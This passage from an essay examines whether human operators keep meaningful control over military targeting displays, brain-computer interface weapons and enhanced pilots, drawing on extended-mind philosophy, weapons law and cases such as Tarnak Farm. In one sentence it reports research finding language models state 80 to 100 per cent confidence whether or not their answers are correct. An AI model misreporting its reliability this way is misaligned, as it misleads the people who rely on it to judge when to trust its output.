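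*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tension in the use of large language models. Otto doesn't check his notebook for errors, but users should check what a language model writes, so the paper concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

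The philosopher Kim Sterelny also argued that because other people can falsify a notebook, its owner has reason to guard against deception in a way that he doesn't with his own memory. Clark accepts that if Otto noticed tampering and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. Otto is probably safe, because few people would bother to forge his entries. But an enemy who can protect a launcher by putting an inflatable copy beside it has a strong reason to falsify what an operator's display shows. The operator should therefore be suspicious, and by Clark's standard her suspicion keeps the display from being part of her mind.

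Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). According to the summary in *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle become parts of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", or critical habits that ensure the thinking they delegate improves their minds instead of degrading them. Margondai and colleagues similarly propose a separate category of "adaptive extension", in which the user's trust matches the device's reliability.

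People trust their own memories selectively. Inga relies on hers for the address of a museum, but she might check the date of a flight. Since Clark requires only that endorsement be more or less automatic, an occasional check wouldn't prevent a device from counting as part of the mind. An operator could accept the display's map and clock without checking them and still examine every label that identifies a target. This avoids the conflict by making only the map and clock part of her mind. The labels, which matter most for control, remain outside it.

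She could also save time by checking only the doubtful labels, but she needs a way to identify them. Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers and gets 64 of them wrong. If labels with lower scores are more likely to be wrong, 24 of the errors might be among the 800 labels with high scores, and 40 among the 200 with low scores. If she checks only the low-scoring labels and catches nine errors in ten, she removes 36 errors and leaves 28. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, only about 13 errors are among the 200 labels she checks, and more than 50 remain afterward.

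An AI assistant may be closer to the second case. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were correct.

Selective trust also requires the user to stay skilled enough to check the device's output. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced endoscopists whose hospitals had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. The endoscopists found adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study is weak evidence of lost skill, since it covered only nineteen endoscopists and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

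People learn how far to trust their memories by discovering when they are wrong. If Inga walks to the wrong street, she finds no museum there, but an operator who mistakes a lorry for a launcher and fires at it may never discover the error. An army could provide some of this feedback by testing operators on vehicles it has already identified and showing them where the display goes wrong.

### Is the display really part of her mind?

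Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa deny that notebooks and similar aids are parts of human minds. Their best-known objection is that something can be coupled to a process without being part of it. Thinking stops soon after the heart stops, but the heart is not part of anyone's reasoning. Similarly, Otto's need for his notebook to find the museum doesn't show that the notebook is part of his memory.

*The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), as Clark reports it, argues that notes on paper get their meaning from conventions, while brain states have meaning of their own. It also points out that human memory follows regular patterns, such as primacy and recency effects, in which people recall the first and last items of a list best. It argues that interesting laws are unlikely to cover people's use of aids as varied as notebooks, tattoos and photo albums.

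Clark replies that conventional symbols can take part in thinking, for example when someone pictures overlapping circles to solve a problem in logic. In his view, the entry in Otto's notebook is part of his mind because of the way it guides his reasoning and choices. A heart keeps the brain alive but holds no information that guides them. Clark doesn't claim that a notebook works like a brain in detail, or that it could think by itself, which a single neuron can't do either. His reply shows that he and Chalmers rely on more than coupling. But it will mainly convince people who already define mental states by their function, and Clark admits that he can't argue the case much further with anyone whose intuitions differ.

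The question of control doesn't depend on whether a device is part of the mind or only affects it. Telakivi and colleagues note, following other philosophers, that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation are the same in both cases. If a false label leads the operator to fire at a school bus, she was badly informed either way.

Whether a device counts as part of a person's mind might still affect how seriously we take interference with it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. But *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system only supports people's reasoning from outside, anyone who systematically disrupts it needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off.

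### Devices that change

Otto writes his notebook himself, but an engineer in another country can alter an operator's display overnight. Suppose the software draws a red square around every vehicle that scores above 90, and an update lowers the threshold to 80. The next morning, the squares look the same and the operator reacts to them as before, although more of them now surround lorries. She resembles Twin Otto, except that somebody else has made the false entry. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a tampered entry, and leave the question open. The operator's control depends more on whether anyone has told her about the update. If she knows, she can examine the squares more carefully until she has learned what they now mean.

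A display might also learn from its operator's approvals. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when an AI system may become part of its user's cognition: the two adapt to each other, the system performs an equivalent function, and they are causally coupled. By these criteria, such a display is a better candidate than one that never changes, but it may give the operator less control. If she tends to mistake water tankers for launchers, the display will start ranking tankers higher, and she will take this as confirmation.

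Frequent changes make it harder to know when to trust the device. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* notes that researchers who study people and machines often describe trust as "mutual predictability". An operator may find a display harder to predict after an update even if it has become more accurate on average.

The device may also serve someone else's aims. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* observes that people extend their minds into phones that other parties own, monitor and in some ways manipulate, and that these parties probably have material interests of their own. Serving someone else's aims is normal in an army, and an operator can carry out her commander's plan and still control what she does. Hidden aims are more worrying, for example if a contractor sets a low threshold to advertise a high detection rate.

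Telakivi and colleagues imagine a busy father called Reko who uses an AI app to plan his days. It schedules his tasks, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to give up a task. Eventually his choices come from the app rather than from him, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he has lost the ability to choose freely. Otto's notebook did not take away this ability, because it supplied only an address and the wish to see the exhibition was his own. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the term "midtended cognition" for cases in which generative AI takes part in forming a person's intentions, with drawing and writing as examples.

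A display that proposes the next target is closer to Reko's app than to Otto's notebook. A proposal doesn't take control from the operator if she can still recognise a reason to reject it and act on that reason. If she can't, the device has taken control from her, whether or not we call it part of her mind.

### People who already depend on devices

Riku, another character whom Telakivi and colleagues imagine, gains control by depending on a device, although Reko's story might suggest that people lose control once they can no longer manage without one. Riku can't read emotions in other people's behaviour, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A smart helmet that detects emotions in faces and voices lets him take other people's feelings into account, so he responds to more reasons with it than without it.

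In her essay *A Leg to Stand On* (2006), the film scholar Vivian Sobchack describes living with a prosthetic leg. She usually doesn't notice it while walking, just as other people don't notice their legs. She relies on the prosthesis, but she still decides where to go. Depending on a device therefore doesn't by itself mean that a person lacks control. If it did, Sobchack, Riku and a pilot who can't read a screen without glasses would all lack it.

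Disability scholars have criticised how writers on cyborgs use people like Sobchack as examples. Haraway's manifesto suggested that severely disabled people might have the most intense experiences of merging with devices. In *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), Alison Kafer objects that cyborg theorists tend to treat disabled people as self-evident cyborgs while paying little attention to their lives and politics. The image of a seamless hybrid leaves out the fact that a prosthesis may be expensive or painful, or may break, and it is just as unreliable a guide to soldiers with implants.

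In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) offer a more useful test, asking designers to consider whether a person gets to decide rather than whether they can do a task. They analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things without help. But someone who moves about "independently" in a power wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and maintenance, and some wheelchair users would rather have a carer do a task than spend the effort a device requires. Jang and colleagues use "dependence" for a situation in which others impose the terms, whether the person is alone with a device or has a human helper.

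For an operator, the test is whether she can switch off the labels, slow down the list, refuse an implant or have it removed later. Soldiers probably have fewer such choices than most people who use assistive technology. The test is also not enough on its own when the device is a weapon, because an operator makes decisions about other people's lives, while a wheelchair user mostly makes decisions about her own. An operator who freely chooses a display and then approves whatever it proposes has decided how she will depend on it, but nobody is checking the labels on behalf of the people in the vehicles.

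## Who decides when a brain signal fires a weapon?

An operator who disagrees with what her display shows can ignore it if she has enough time. If the weapon were connected to her brain, she might not have time, because some brain–computer interfaces respond to brain activity before the user is aware of it. It would then be unclear whether anybody had decided to fire.

### Active and reactive interfaces

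An active interface reads a command that the user forms on purpose. The soldier in Koecke's study uses one when he imagines pushing a button with his right hand. It works in four steps:

1. The user imagines a particular movement.
2. Electrodes pick up the electrical activity that accompanies the imagined movement. Implanted electrodes get a much clearer signal than electrodes outside the scalp.
3. Software compares this activity with patterns that stand for particular commands.
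4. If it finds a match, it sends the command to the device.

A reactive interface uses the brain's response to something the user sees, so the user doesn't have to give a command. Engineers commonly use rapid serial visual presentation, in which the user watches a stream of images and looks for one kind of object, such as a person with a gun. A new image appears every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The user's brain produces a characteristic electrical response about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the object appears, and the software detects this response and identifies the image that caused it.

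The last step is hard because the image may be gone by the time the brain responds to it. Suppose a new image appears every 200 milliseconds and the software detects a response 700 milliseconds after the sequence starts. The image shown at 200 milliseconds or the one shown at 400 could have caused it. The software needs an estimate of how quickly this user responds, or it may pick the wrong image.

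Koecke writes that the response comes before the user is aware of having seen the object. Neuroscientists dispute this, and some treat the P300, a well-known response of this kind, as a sign that a person has become aware of something. For control, it matters more whether the user can still intervene after the response occurs.

### A sentry system and its false alarms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has tested a system that uses such responses. Its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System was meant to help sentries, who spend hours watching scenery in which nothing happens. HRL Laboratories, the developer, describes the system in *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011). A 120-megapixel camera covers a 120-degree field of view, and software selects images that may show a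 threat. A person then looks through these images wearing a cap of electrodes that records when their brain detects something.

Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* describes a surveillance system that uses spikes in brain activity to mark images for further review, not to fire weapons.

MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports a test in which a participant reviewed footage from military sites in desert and rain forest. The system caught 91 per cent of incidents, such as people on foot or approaching vehicles. In some earlier military studies, people had noticed only 47 per cent of visible dangers. The false alarm rate was 35 per cent for the software alone and 0.2 per cent with the human. Military Embedded Systems gives the counts behind these rates: out of 2,304 "target events", the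 software alone produced 810 false alarms, and adding the operator's brain reduced them to five an hour. DARPA also said that adding radar brought detection close to 100 per cent. The agency and its contractor published these results themselves, and good results on test footage may not carry over to a real guard post.

Five false alarms an hour are a small burden for a sentry, who can look again, but they would be disastrous if each one fired a gun. The 0.2 per cent figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all events, not of all alarms. If an hour contained ten real threats, the system would catch about nine and raise five false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms would be false.

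The participant also had an easier task than a soldier with a gun, because the system only had to detect people and vehicles, whoever they were. Koecke cites a 2017 experiment in which participants had to engage a person carrying a gun and spare a person without one. Median error rates were between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up.

### Does anyone have such a weapon?

Armed forces have long been interested in brain-controlled weapons. *Brave New World* (White, 2008), an early legal study of the subject, reports that by 2000 a monkey with electrodes in its brain had moved a robotic arm that was 950 kilometres away. In 2007 DARPA and Duke University obtained a patent on a device for reading neural signals. Their application listed weapons among the device's uses, though the patent doesn't show that anyone has built such a weapon.

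In 2025 Mantellassi and Madziwa listed steering uncrewed vehicles by thought as one of the most probable military uses of brain-computer interfaces, but still only a potential one. Gielas's ICRC post on warfare at the speed of thought describes a competition between the United States and China, with Israel and Russia also developing military interfaces. The post's introduction says that the United States and China are already field-testing them, but gives no source. That claim may be consistent with Mantellassi and Madziwa's more cautious account, since DARPA tested its warning system outdoors in Arizona and Hawaii without connecting it to a gun. In September 2026, Lloyd and Lambert's *Neurotechnology & the law* still treated the combatant status and criminal liability of soldiers who use neurotechnology as difficult questions.

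Koecke's two weapons are therefore hypothetical. She put them together from feasibility studies and academic discussions. Mode A is the unmanned vehicle with the imagined button. Mode B uses a similar vehicle but shows the soldier a rapid stream of images of its surroundings. Whenever his brain responds to a target, the gun fires at it. He doesn't decide on each shot, but he can disconnect himself at any time.

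### Is the soldier part of the weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review every new weapon and means of warfare. Koecke's conclusion that the soldier is part of a weapon system but not a weapon himself depends on how she defines these terms.

Koecke takes her definition of a weapon from Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja, who asked in 2018 whether enhanced soldiers are weapons. They define a weapon as an instrument that manifests an offensive capability and that someone can use to apply it. On this definition, the soldier would be a weapon only if the interface turned him into a mere instrument. If a surgeon fused a gun to a soldier's hand, the gun would still be the weapon and the soldier would still be the person using it. Maxwell Mehlman, Patrick Lin and Keith Abney had proposed treating all soldiers as weapons, enhanced or not. According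 to Koecke, Chircop and Liivoja were among those who objected that this proposal degrades the soldier to an instrument of combat.

Mode B is a harder case for her because the soldier's brain functions as an image processor. She still denies that he is a weapon. He is awake, he can end the connection, and his responses draw on what he knows about combat and lawful targets.

"Means of warfare" is a wider term that includes weapon systems, and Koecke adopts a definition of a weapon system that includes the personnel it needs to work. The soldier's brain is the button in Mode A, and both the button and the processor in Mode B. She therefore classes the soldier as a combatant who is also a means of warfare, citing Chircop and Liivoja in support.

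The definition is too broad, since a howitzer can't work without its crew either, and few people would call the gunners a means of warfare. But Koecke has a good practical reason to include the soldier in the review, because testing the interface without a brain would reveal very little about what the gun will hit. Devi Parikh, a computer scientist whom MIT Technology Review interviewed about the sentry system, warned that P300 signals may vary enough to require training or personalised processing. A state can test one rifle and draw conclusions about thousands of copies, but it might have to repeat its test of Mode B for every soldier.

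### Why Koecke considers Mode B unlawful

A lawful weapon must allow its user to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to refrain from attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. Koecke thinks Mode A passes this test because the soldier can hesitate. For Mode B, she borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Near a platoon, a man without a uniform shoots a wolf that took one of his goats, and to the soldiers he looks like an attacker. In Mode B, a soldier's brain might respond to the rifle, and the gun would fire before the soldier noticed the wolf.

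The Protocol doesn't mention "meaningful human control", which Koecke uses as shorthand for the ability to obey the rules on targeting. A soldier has this control if his intention to attack only lawful targets leads, with reasonable certainty, to attacks on only those targets. In Mode B, he would need such control over his own unconscious responses.

Koecke considers two standards the soldier might have to meet. Under an "out-of-the-loop" standard, tests before deployment would be enough. The soldier's unconscious responses would select targets in a simulator, and he would later study the same scenes without time pressure. If his considered judgement nearly always agreed with his responses, he could rely on them in combat. Under an "on-the-loop" standard, he would have to supervise his responses during the operation and be able to intervene.

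Koecke chooses the on-the-loop standard because the law requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious and available precaution. An army could refuse it only if it needed the extra speed, and she gives two reasons why it doesn't. A ban would slow both sides equally, and armies set the pace of combat by choosing their weapons, so they can't use that pace to justify choosing this one.

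She applies the standard using a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, in which several kinds of control together make a weapon's effects predictable.

| Kind of control | What the soldier must be able to do | Does Mode B allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Understand the mission, the interface and the situations in which his responses go wrong | Yes, after enough testing |
| Weaponeering | Judge whether the weapon suits the situation, and leave it switched off if it doesn't | Yes |
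| Context control: settings | Adjust limits during the operation, such as the number of targets the gun may shoot in a given time | Yes |
| Context control: supervision | Watch each attack and abort it | No |

Mode B fails because the brain's response is both the earliest sign of the soldier's choice and the command to fire, so he has no chance to veto the shot. Koecke concludes that without a veto the soldier can't predict that his attacks will be lawful, and that the weapon is unlawful from the outset.

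Some steps in the argument are open to doubt. A ban slows both sides equally only if both obey it, and an army under attack from very fast weapons may not have chosen the pace of the fighting. Koecke also says that the soldier in Mode B can perform no better than the soldier in Mode A. This is plausible for judging whether a target is lawful, but it is an assumption that only a test comparing the two modes could settle.

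However, better computers have strengthened her conclusion. White wrote in 2008 that the brain recognises objects far faster than a computer can, and Koecke repeats the claim. But ordinary detection software now handles 30 video frames a second, or about 33 milliseconds each, while the brain's response takes at least 250 milliseconds, so an army that cared only about speed would leave the brain out. Mode B makes sense only if human responses are more discriminating than software, and an army that values that ability has good reason to give the soldier time to use it.

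Koecke also points out weaknesses in her own argument. The division into active and reactive interfaces is too simple, because researchers are combining the two. Some lawyers would apply the duty of precaution only to particular attacks, so a state could lawfully acquire the weapon but would have to take care when using it.

She also reviews only one expected use of a reactive interface, a machine gun that fires at people, so her finding doesn't show that all reactive interfaces are unlawful. If the same interface fired at incoming drones over empty sea, there would be few civilians to mistake for targets, and most of her argument wouldn't apply.

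### Reflexes

Soldiers without implants often shoot very quickly. A soldier may enter a room, see a man turn towards him with a rifle, and fire before he could have put his decision into words. Koecke accepts that soldiers in combat don't ponder their targets. If the law tolerates this shot, forbidding Mode B requires a reason.

White describes experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet that suggest one possible reason. Libet's subjects watched a dot of light move round a clock face, flexed a wrist whenever they wanted to, and reported where the dot had been when they first felt the intention to move. Brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the subjects became aware of their intention only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet suggested that people still had about 100 milliseconds in which to consciously suppress the movement. A weapon that fired on the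 earlier brain activity would remove the brief veto that a soldier with a rifle would have.

A tenth of a second is a weak basis for a legal distinction. The interpretation of Libet's results is also controversial, and his participants were flexing a wrist for no particular reason, which is not much like deciding whether to shoot somebody.

A better reason is that the brain signal indicates that the soldier has found what he was looking for, but not that he has decided to kill it. A soldier with a rifle may recognise an enemy and not shoot, perhaps because the enemy is raising his hands or because a shot would reveal the soldier's position. However quick his training makes him, recognising the enemy and pulling the trigger are separate steps. In Mode B, the brain's response to recognising the enemy fires the gun. This would be a problem even if the soldier were fully aware of that response.

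A soldier told to look only for people he may lawfully shoot might make some of the legal judgement as he recognises them. But participants made errors of 5 to 12 per cent with the simple rule of sparing unarmed people, and White notes that the brain needs more time for ambiguous objects. Proportionality is harder still, because a picture of a house does not show how much destroying it would help the campaign.

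### The off switch and the earlier decision

Being able to disconnect himself doesn't give the soldier in Mode B control over individual shots, though Koecke relies on this ability when she says that he keeps his freedom of action. Suppose a new image appears every 200 milliseconds and the gun shoots the goatherd. If the soldier needs two seconds to realise this and disconnect, ten more images will have passed. Disconnecting is too late to help the goatherd, though it may protect people who would have appeared later.

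Looking at what the soldier decided beforehand is more promising. He chose to connect himself at this place and time, and he intended to shoot only fighters. Wood argued that a commander can control a weapon she can't recall if she sets suitable limits before launch. Accepting this for a missile while insisting on a veto over every shot in Mode B would be inconsistent, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

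The commander's case differs from that of the soldier in Mode B in two ways. She may have no better way of attacking a distant tank, while he could decide for himself when to fire. She also knows what sets her weapon off. A sensor that reacts to hot engines today will react to them tomorrow, but a soldier's responses may change when he is exhausted, or when a man in a red jacket has just shot at him. His earlier intention covers a shot only if he could foresee what would trigger the gun. He might be able to foresee this in a desert that contains only tanks. In the goatherd's village, he sincerely intended to spare civilians, but the response that fired the gun did not reflect that intention.

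His decision to connect still matters for responsibility. Like a drunk driver who chose to drink, he may be answerable for a shot he couldn't prevent when it happened.

### Thought and act

White argues that brain-controlled weapons challenge criminal law by "effacing the distinction between thought and act". Criminal law generally requires a voluntary act as well as a guilty mind. White says it requires an act because courts have had no way to prove what somebody was thinking, and because it seems unfair to punish people for bad thoughts that harm nobody. A brain-controlled weapon might weaken both reasons by recording the thought and turning it into harm.

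He considers weapons that could fire in response to recognition (as in Mode B), to the brain activity that precedes a movement, or even to a prediction. In one study he cites, a computer predicted from brain activity what people would do, and was right 71 per cent of the time. A gun with this accuracy would misjudge its operator nearly three times in ten. If it killed a civilian, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that the operator had acted at all.

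White nevertheless thinks that international law most likely permits these weapons, provided that pilots can control them accurately. He argues partly that armies have used unmanned aircraft for decades without the aircraft being found illegal. But the legality of the aircraft is little evidence that firing their weapons by brain signal is legal. He proposes holding commanders responsible more often, while Koecke's review would stop Mode B before anybody used it. Her approach seems better for civilians because it could prevent their deaths, rather than punish a commander afterwards.

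White's claim about thought and act fits Mode B well. When the gun fires, the soldier has only looked at pictures, and his last voluntary act was to connect himself. In Mode A, imagining the button is a voluntary act, even though nobody can see it.

Koecke may still be too quick to approve of Mode A. People can normally imagine an action without performing it, but this soldier can't safely imagine pushing the button. He might imagine it while remembering his last shot, or because somebody has just told him not to push it. Gielas adds that the software must interpret sometimes ambiguous brain activity. After an accidental killing, investigators may not be able to tell whether the soldier meant to fire, the device malfunctioned or the software misread him. Mantellassi and Madziwa also report research showing that attackers could feed false signals into a connected interface. Designers could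 reduce some of these risks, for example by requiring the soldier to confirm the command with a second imagined movement.

### Deliberation takes time

Noll (2014) makes the most sweeping objection in *Weaponising neurotechnology*, arguing that the law of war presupposes thinking that is tied to language and takes place in one human being. According to Koecke, Noll holds that a soldier must conduct an inner dialogue to judge proportionality, so a judgement made unconsciously can't count as applying the law. She replies that soldiers under fire don't reason in sentences either, and that the law leaves them a fairly broad margin of judgement.

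Noll's condition seems too strict. It would exclude the reflex shot, and probably the air strike in which planners did the reasoning and the pilot released the bomb without seeing the target. People can reason in words and act on the conclusion later. A soldier who has discussed with his unit when to hold fire may apply what they concluded without repeating the discussion in his head.

His argument about time is stronger. He thinks a state could apply the law to such weapons only by reviewing each decision so thoroughly that the weapons would lose the speed the state wanted them for. Suppose the designers of Mode B make the gun wait so that the soldier can cancel the shot. The soldier's brain responds after 300 milliseconds. If he needs another 500 to understand the picture and 500 more to cancel, the gun has to wait 1.3 seconds before firing, and he could have pulled an ordinary trigger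 in that time.

Engineers might try to shorten the wait by having the brain cancel the shot as well. Gielas describes experiments that correct robots' behaviour using error-related potentials, which are rapid brain responses to a mistake. If the soldier's brain produced one after the software had selected the goatherd, the gun could hold fire without waiting for the soldier to think. That might well save the goatherd, but the soldier would not have decided either to target him or to spare him, because both would have resulted from unconscious brain responses.

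## Can enhancing the operator restore control over fast machines?

If a machine acts faster than a person can supervise it, designers could slow the machine down. Armies dislike this answer because a slower weapon may lose. Some military planners would rather speed up the person, with drugs, sensors or brain implants, so that she can keep up and stay in charge. The operator would still make the decision, only faster, whereas in Koecke's Mode B the gun saved time by firing before the soldier had decided anything.

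### The weakest link

In the US Army report *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) forecast how machines built into the body could improve soldiers by 2050. They examined enhanced eyes, enhanced hearing, a network of optical threads under the skin to stimulate the muscles, and brain implants that send and receive data. They expected only the implants to be revolutionary. Operators currently control drones and remote weapons from workstations that are complicated and convey limited information. An implant could let one person direct several machines at once and receive their data directly in the brain.

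Emanuel and colleagues predicted that specialists such as pilots and drone operators would be using neural implants by 2030, which now looks optimistic. They noted that nobody knew whether surgeons could reverse the procedure. Their findings were not official policy.

British and German defence planners made a similar case in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), which isn't official policy either. They describe people as central to war but also its "weakest link", because machines are rapidly outpacing them in processing power, speed of action and endurance. A missile that travels a mile per second leaves too little time for people to make crucial decisions on their own. The planners call augmentation the "binding agent" between people and machines, and think that brain interfaces linked to machine learning could improve both the speed and quality of decisions. But they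 consider the interfaces technologically immature, and advise armies to get sleep, nutrition and hydration right first.

The best historical example cited by proponents of enhancing operators does little to support making them faster. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov overrode an automated warning system that had wrongly identified an American missile attack. He doubted the alarm partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles, and a faster connection to the system would only have given him the false alarm sooner.

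### A pilot and five drones

Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, examines the proposal using the case of armed drones that fly beside a crewed fighter jet. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, envisaged up to five drones per jet and compared the pilot to a quarterback who calls the plays. The pilot might tell the drones where to fly and what to search for, and take over from their software when necessary. Being close to the drones helps her control them, because short-range signals are harder to jam and don't have to travel by satellite. But she also has to fly her own jet and fight. If the software quickly sends her a list of targets that includes an airliner it has mistaken for an enemy aircraft, she may overlook the error.

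Enemark considers three responses. Armies could abandon human control, but he thinks this would sometimes be too risky militarily and unacceptable ethically. They could limit the AI's speed, but they need to outpace the enemy. Or they could improve the pilot's cognition. Drugs can keep her alert, but they take time to work and don't speed up the exchange of data. A two-way brain–computer interface might speed it up. Because the brain reacts faster than the body moves, she might then stop a strike in time to save the airliner, or a civilian who has walked into the target area. Enemark accepts that this would be a humanitarian benefit.

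The benefit may be small, however, because pressing a button takes up little of a supervisor's time. Suppose each drone proposes one target a minute. The pilot needs 3 seconds to take in the information, 15 to judge it and 1 to answer, or 19 seconds per target. She can therefore supervise three drones properly (60 ÷ 19 ≈ 3.2). If an interface removes the last second, she can still supervise only three (60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3). If it also puts the information into her brain instantly, she can supervise four (60 ÷ 15 = 4). To supervise five, she would have to judge each target in 12 seconds.

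These figures are invented, and a single second can matter a great deal once a missile is in the air. But they illustrate that much of the time goes to judging. An interface can save much more time only by doing some of that judging, and then it is no longer obvious that the pilot has regained control.

### The captured pilot and the merged pilot

Enemark has two reasons for rejecting such interfaces even if they work. The first is the risk to a captured pilot who has an implant. Captors normally disarm a prisoner, who then ceases to be a lawful target. But they can't easily disarm someone who might still summon a nearby drone with her brain. Unless they can jam the signal, they might reasonably regard her as a continuing threat, even if she has no intention of fighting on. They might kill her quickly or force her to have the implant surgically removed. They might even treat every captured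 pilot this way, merely on suspicion of having an implant.

This is a serious danger, but it depends on the implant's design. Emanuel and colleagues envisage external processors and transmitters. If the implant can't reach the drones without them, her captors could disarm her by taking them away. But the captors would need to know that this had disarmed her, and if they are frightened, they may not wait to find out.

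Enemark's second objection is that a two-way interface could weaken the pilot's moral agency. The drones' AI would send data directly into her brain. She might come to feel "at one" with the system she is supposed to supervise, so that overriding it no longer made sense to her. Her judgement would then have no independent influence on the weapon, and she would have lost meaningful human control. Enemark quotes an opposing prediction by Anika Binnendijk and colleagues that such interfaces could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines and remain effectively engaged in decisions. He replies that people connected to an AI might become its followers.

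Neither objection applies to every kind of enhancement.

| Enhancement | Danger on capture? | Risk of merging with the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Better sleep and nutrition | No | No |
| Stimulant drugs | No | No, though some may cause dissociation |
| Scalp electrodes that only send commands | No | No; the data still arrives on a screen |
| Implant that only sends commands | Yes | No; the data still arrives on a screen |
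| Scalp device that also sends data into the brain | No | Yes |
| Implant that also sends data into the brain | Yes | Yes |

Even for the devices in the last two rows, Enemark's second objection is a prediction about how people would react. People can reject information that feels like their own perception. A pilot turning in cloud may feel, because of her inner ear, that she is flying level, and instructors teach her to believe the instruments instead. She can override the sensation because she can check it against another source. A pilot with an implant might override what it conveys if she could also look at the airliner or ask a controller about it. If everything she knows about the airliner comes through the implant, Enemark's worry is justified.

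The worry is greater if the device adjusts the pilot's thinking as well as informing her, because she can learn to distrust a picture but not an adjustment she isn't aware of. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* discusses closed-loop devices, which detect a state such as overload or anxiety and stimulate the brain to correct it. He compares them to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what we meant before we notice.

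### Tarnak Farm

Air forces have decades of experience with stimulant drugs, one kind of enhancement. According to Enemark, the Royal Air Force issued Benzedrine, an amphetamine, in the Second World War, and the US Air Force authorised dextroamphetamine in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

In April 2002, two American F-16 pilots, Major Harry Schmidt and Major William Umbach, were returning from a long night patrol over Afghanistan when they saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers holding a live-fire exercise at a range called Tarnak Farm. Schmidt asked for permission to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to stand by and then to hold fire. Schmidt said he was attacking in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb that killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

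Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine, which the air force issued as "go pills". Their lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired their judgement, and that the pilots were not really free to refuse it because they might be grounded for refusing. They also argued that nobody had told the pilots about the exercise. Air force officials replied that taking the pills was voluntary and that the drug had a long record of safe use.

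American and Canadian investigators mainly blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline but also criticised failings in the pilots' chain of command. The air force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter and other offences but later dropped the manslaughter charges. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about 5,700 dollars. The military thus treated a pilot as a responsible human controller even though he had taken a stimulant it had issued.

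We can't tell from one bombing whether the drug played a part. Without it, Schmidt might still have attacked, and fatigue might have made him more dangerous. The case does show that alertness is only part of control. Schmidt was awake enough to find a target and hit it, and the soldiers would have lived if he had waited. Tests of an enhancement that helps people act quickly should therefore measure how well they hold back as well as how well they stay awake. Enemark reports that the US Air Force later replaced amphetamines with modafinil, another alertness drug, because of concerns about impaired judgement and addiction.

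### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, uses the centaur, half human and half horse, as a model for teams of people and machines. The person supplies judgement and flexibility, and the machines supply speed, sensors and strength. The idea comes from chess. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) pointed out that mixed teams of people and computers played better than either alone, and predicted the same for combat. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds little, so the comparison is less encouraging than it was.

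Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to resemble the minotaur instead, with a machine as the head and people as the body. AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can rank targets, but robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun, so armies will find it easier to replace people who give directions than people who do physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work like this, with algorithms directing workers to the items they need to collect. A headset that advises soldiers could lead to the same arrangement in an infantry squad. Once its advice is usually better than their own judgment, a soldier who ignores it endangers the others, so the advice gradually becomes, in effect, an order.

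They think this could be right as well as likely, because it might prevent friendly-fire deaths and win battles. The thought of machines sending people to their deaths troubles them, but they find it hard to say why this is worse than human commanders doing so.

An augmented operator could be either a centaur or a minotaur. The clearest minotaur is the soldier with optical threads under his skin. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that a controller could take over the movements of his limbs, letting a novice perform a task like a professional. The pilot with five drones looks like a centaur because she directs them. But Enemark reports that the designers of the British-led Tempest fighter plan to put sensors in the pilot's helmet and let AI take over if the readings suggest that she is overwhelmed or unconscious. An overwhelmed pilot, unlike an unconscious one, may still have some control, and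 sensors meant to help her could cause her to lose it.

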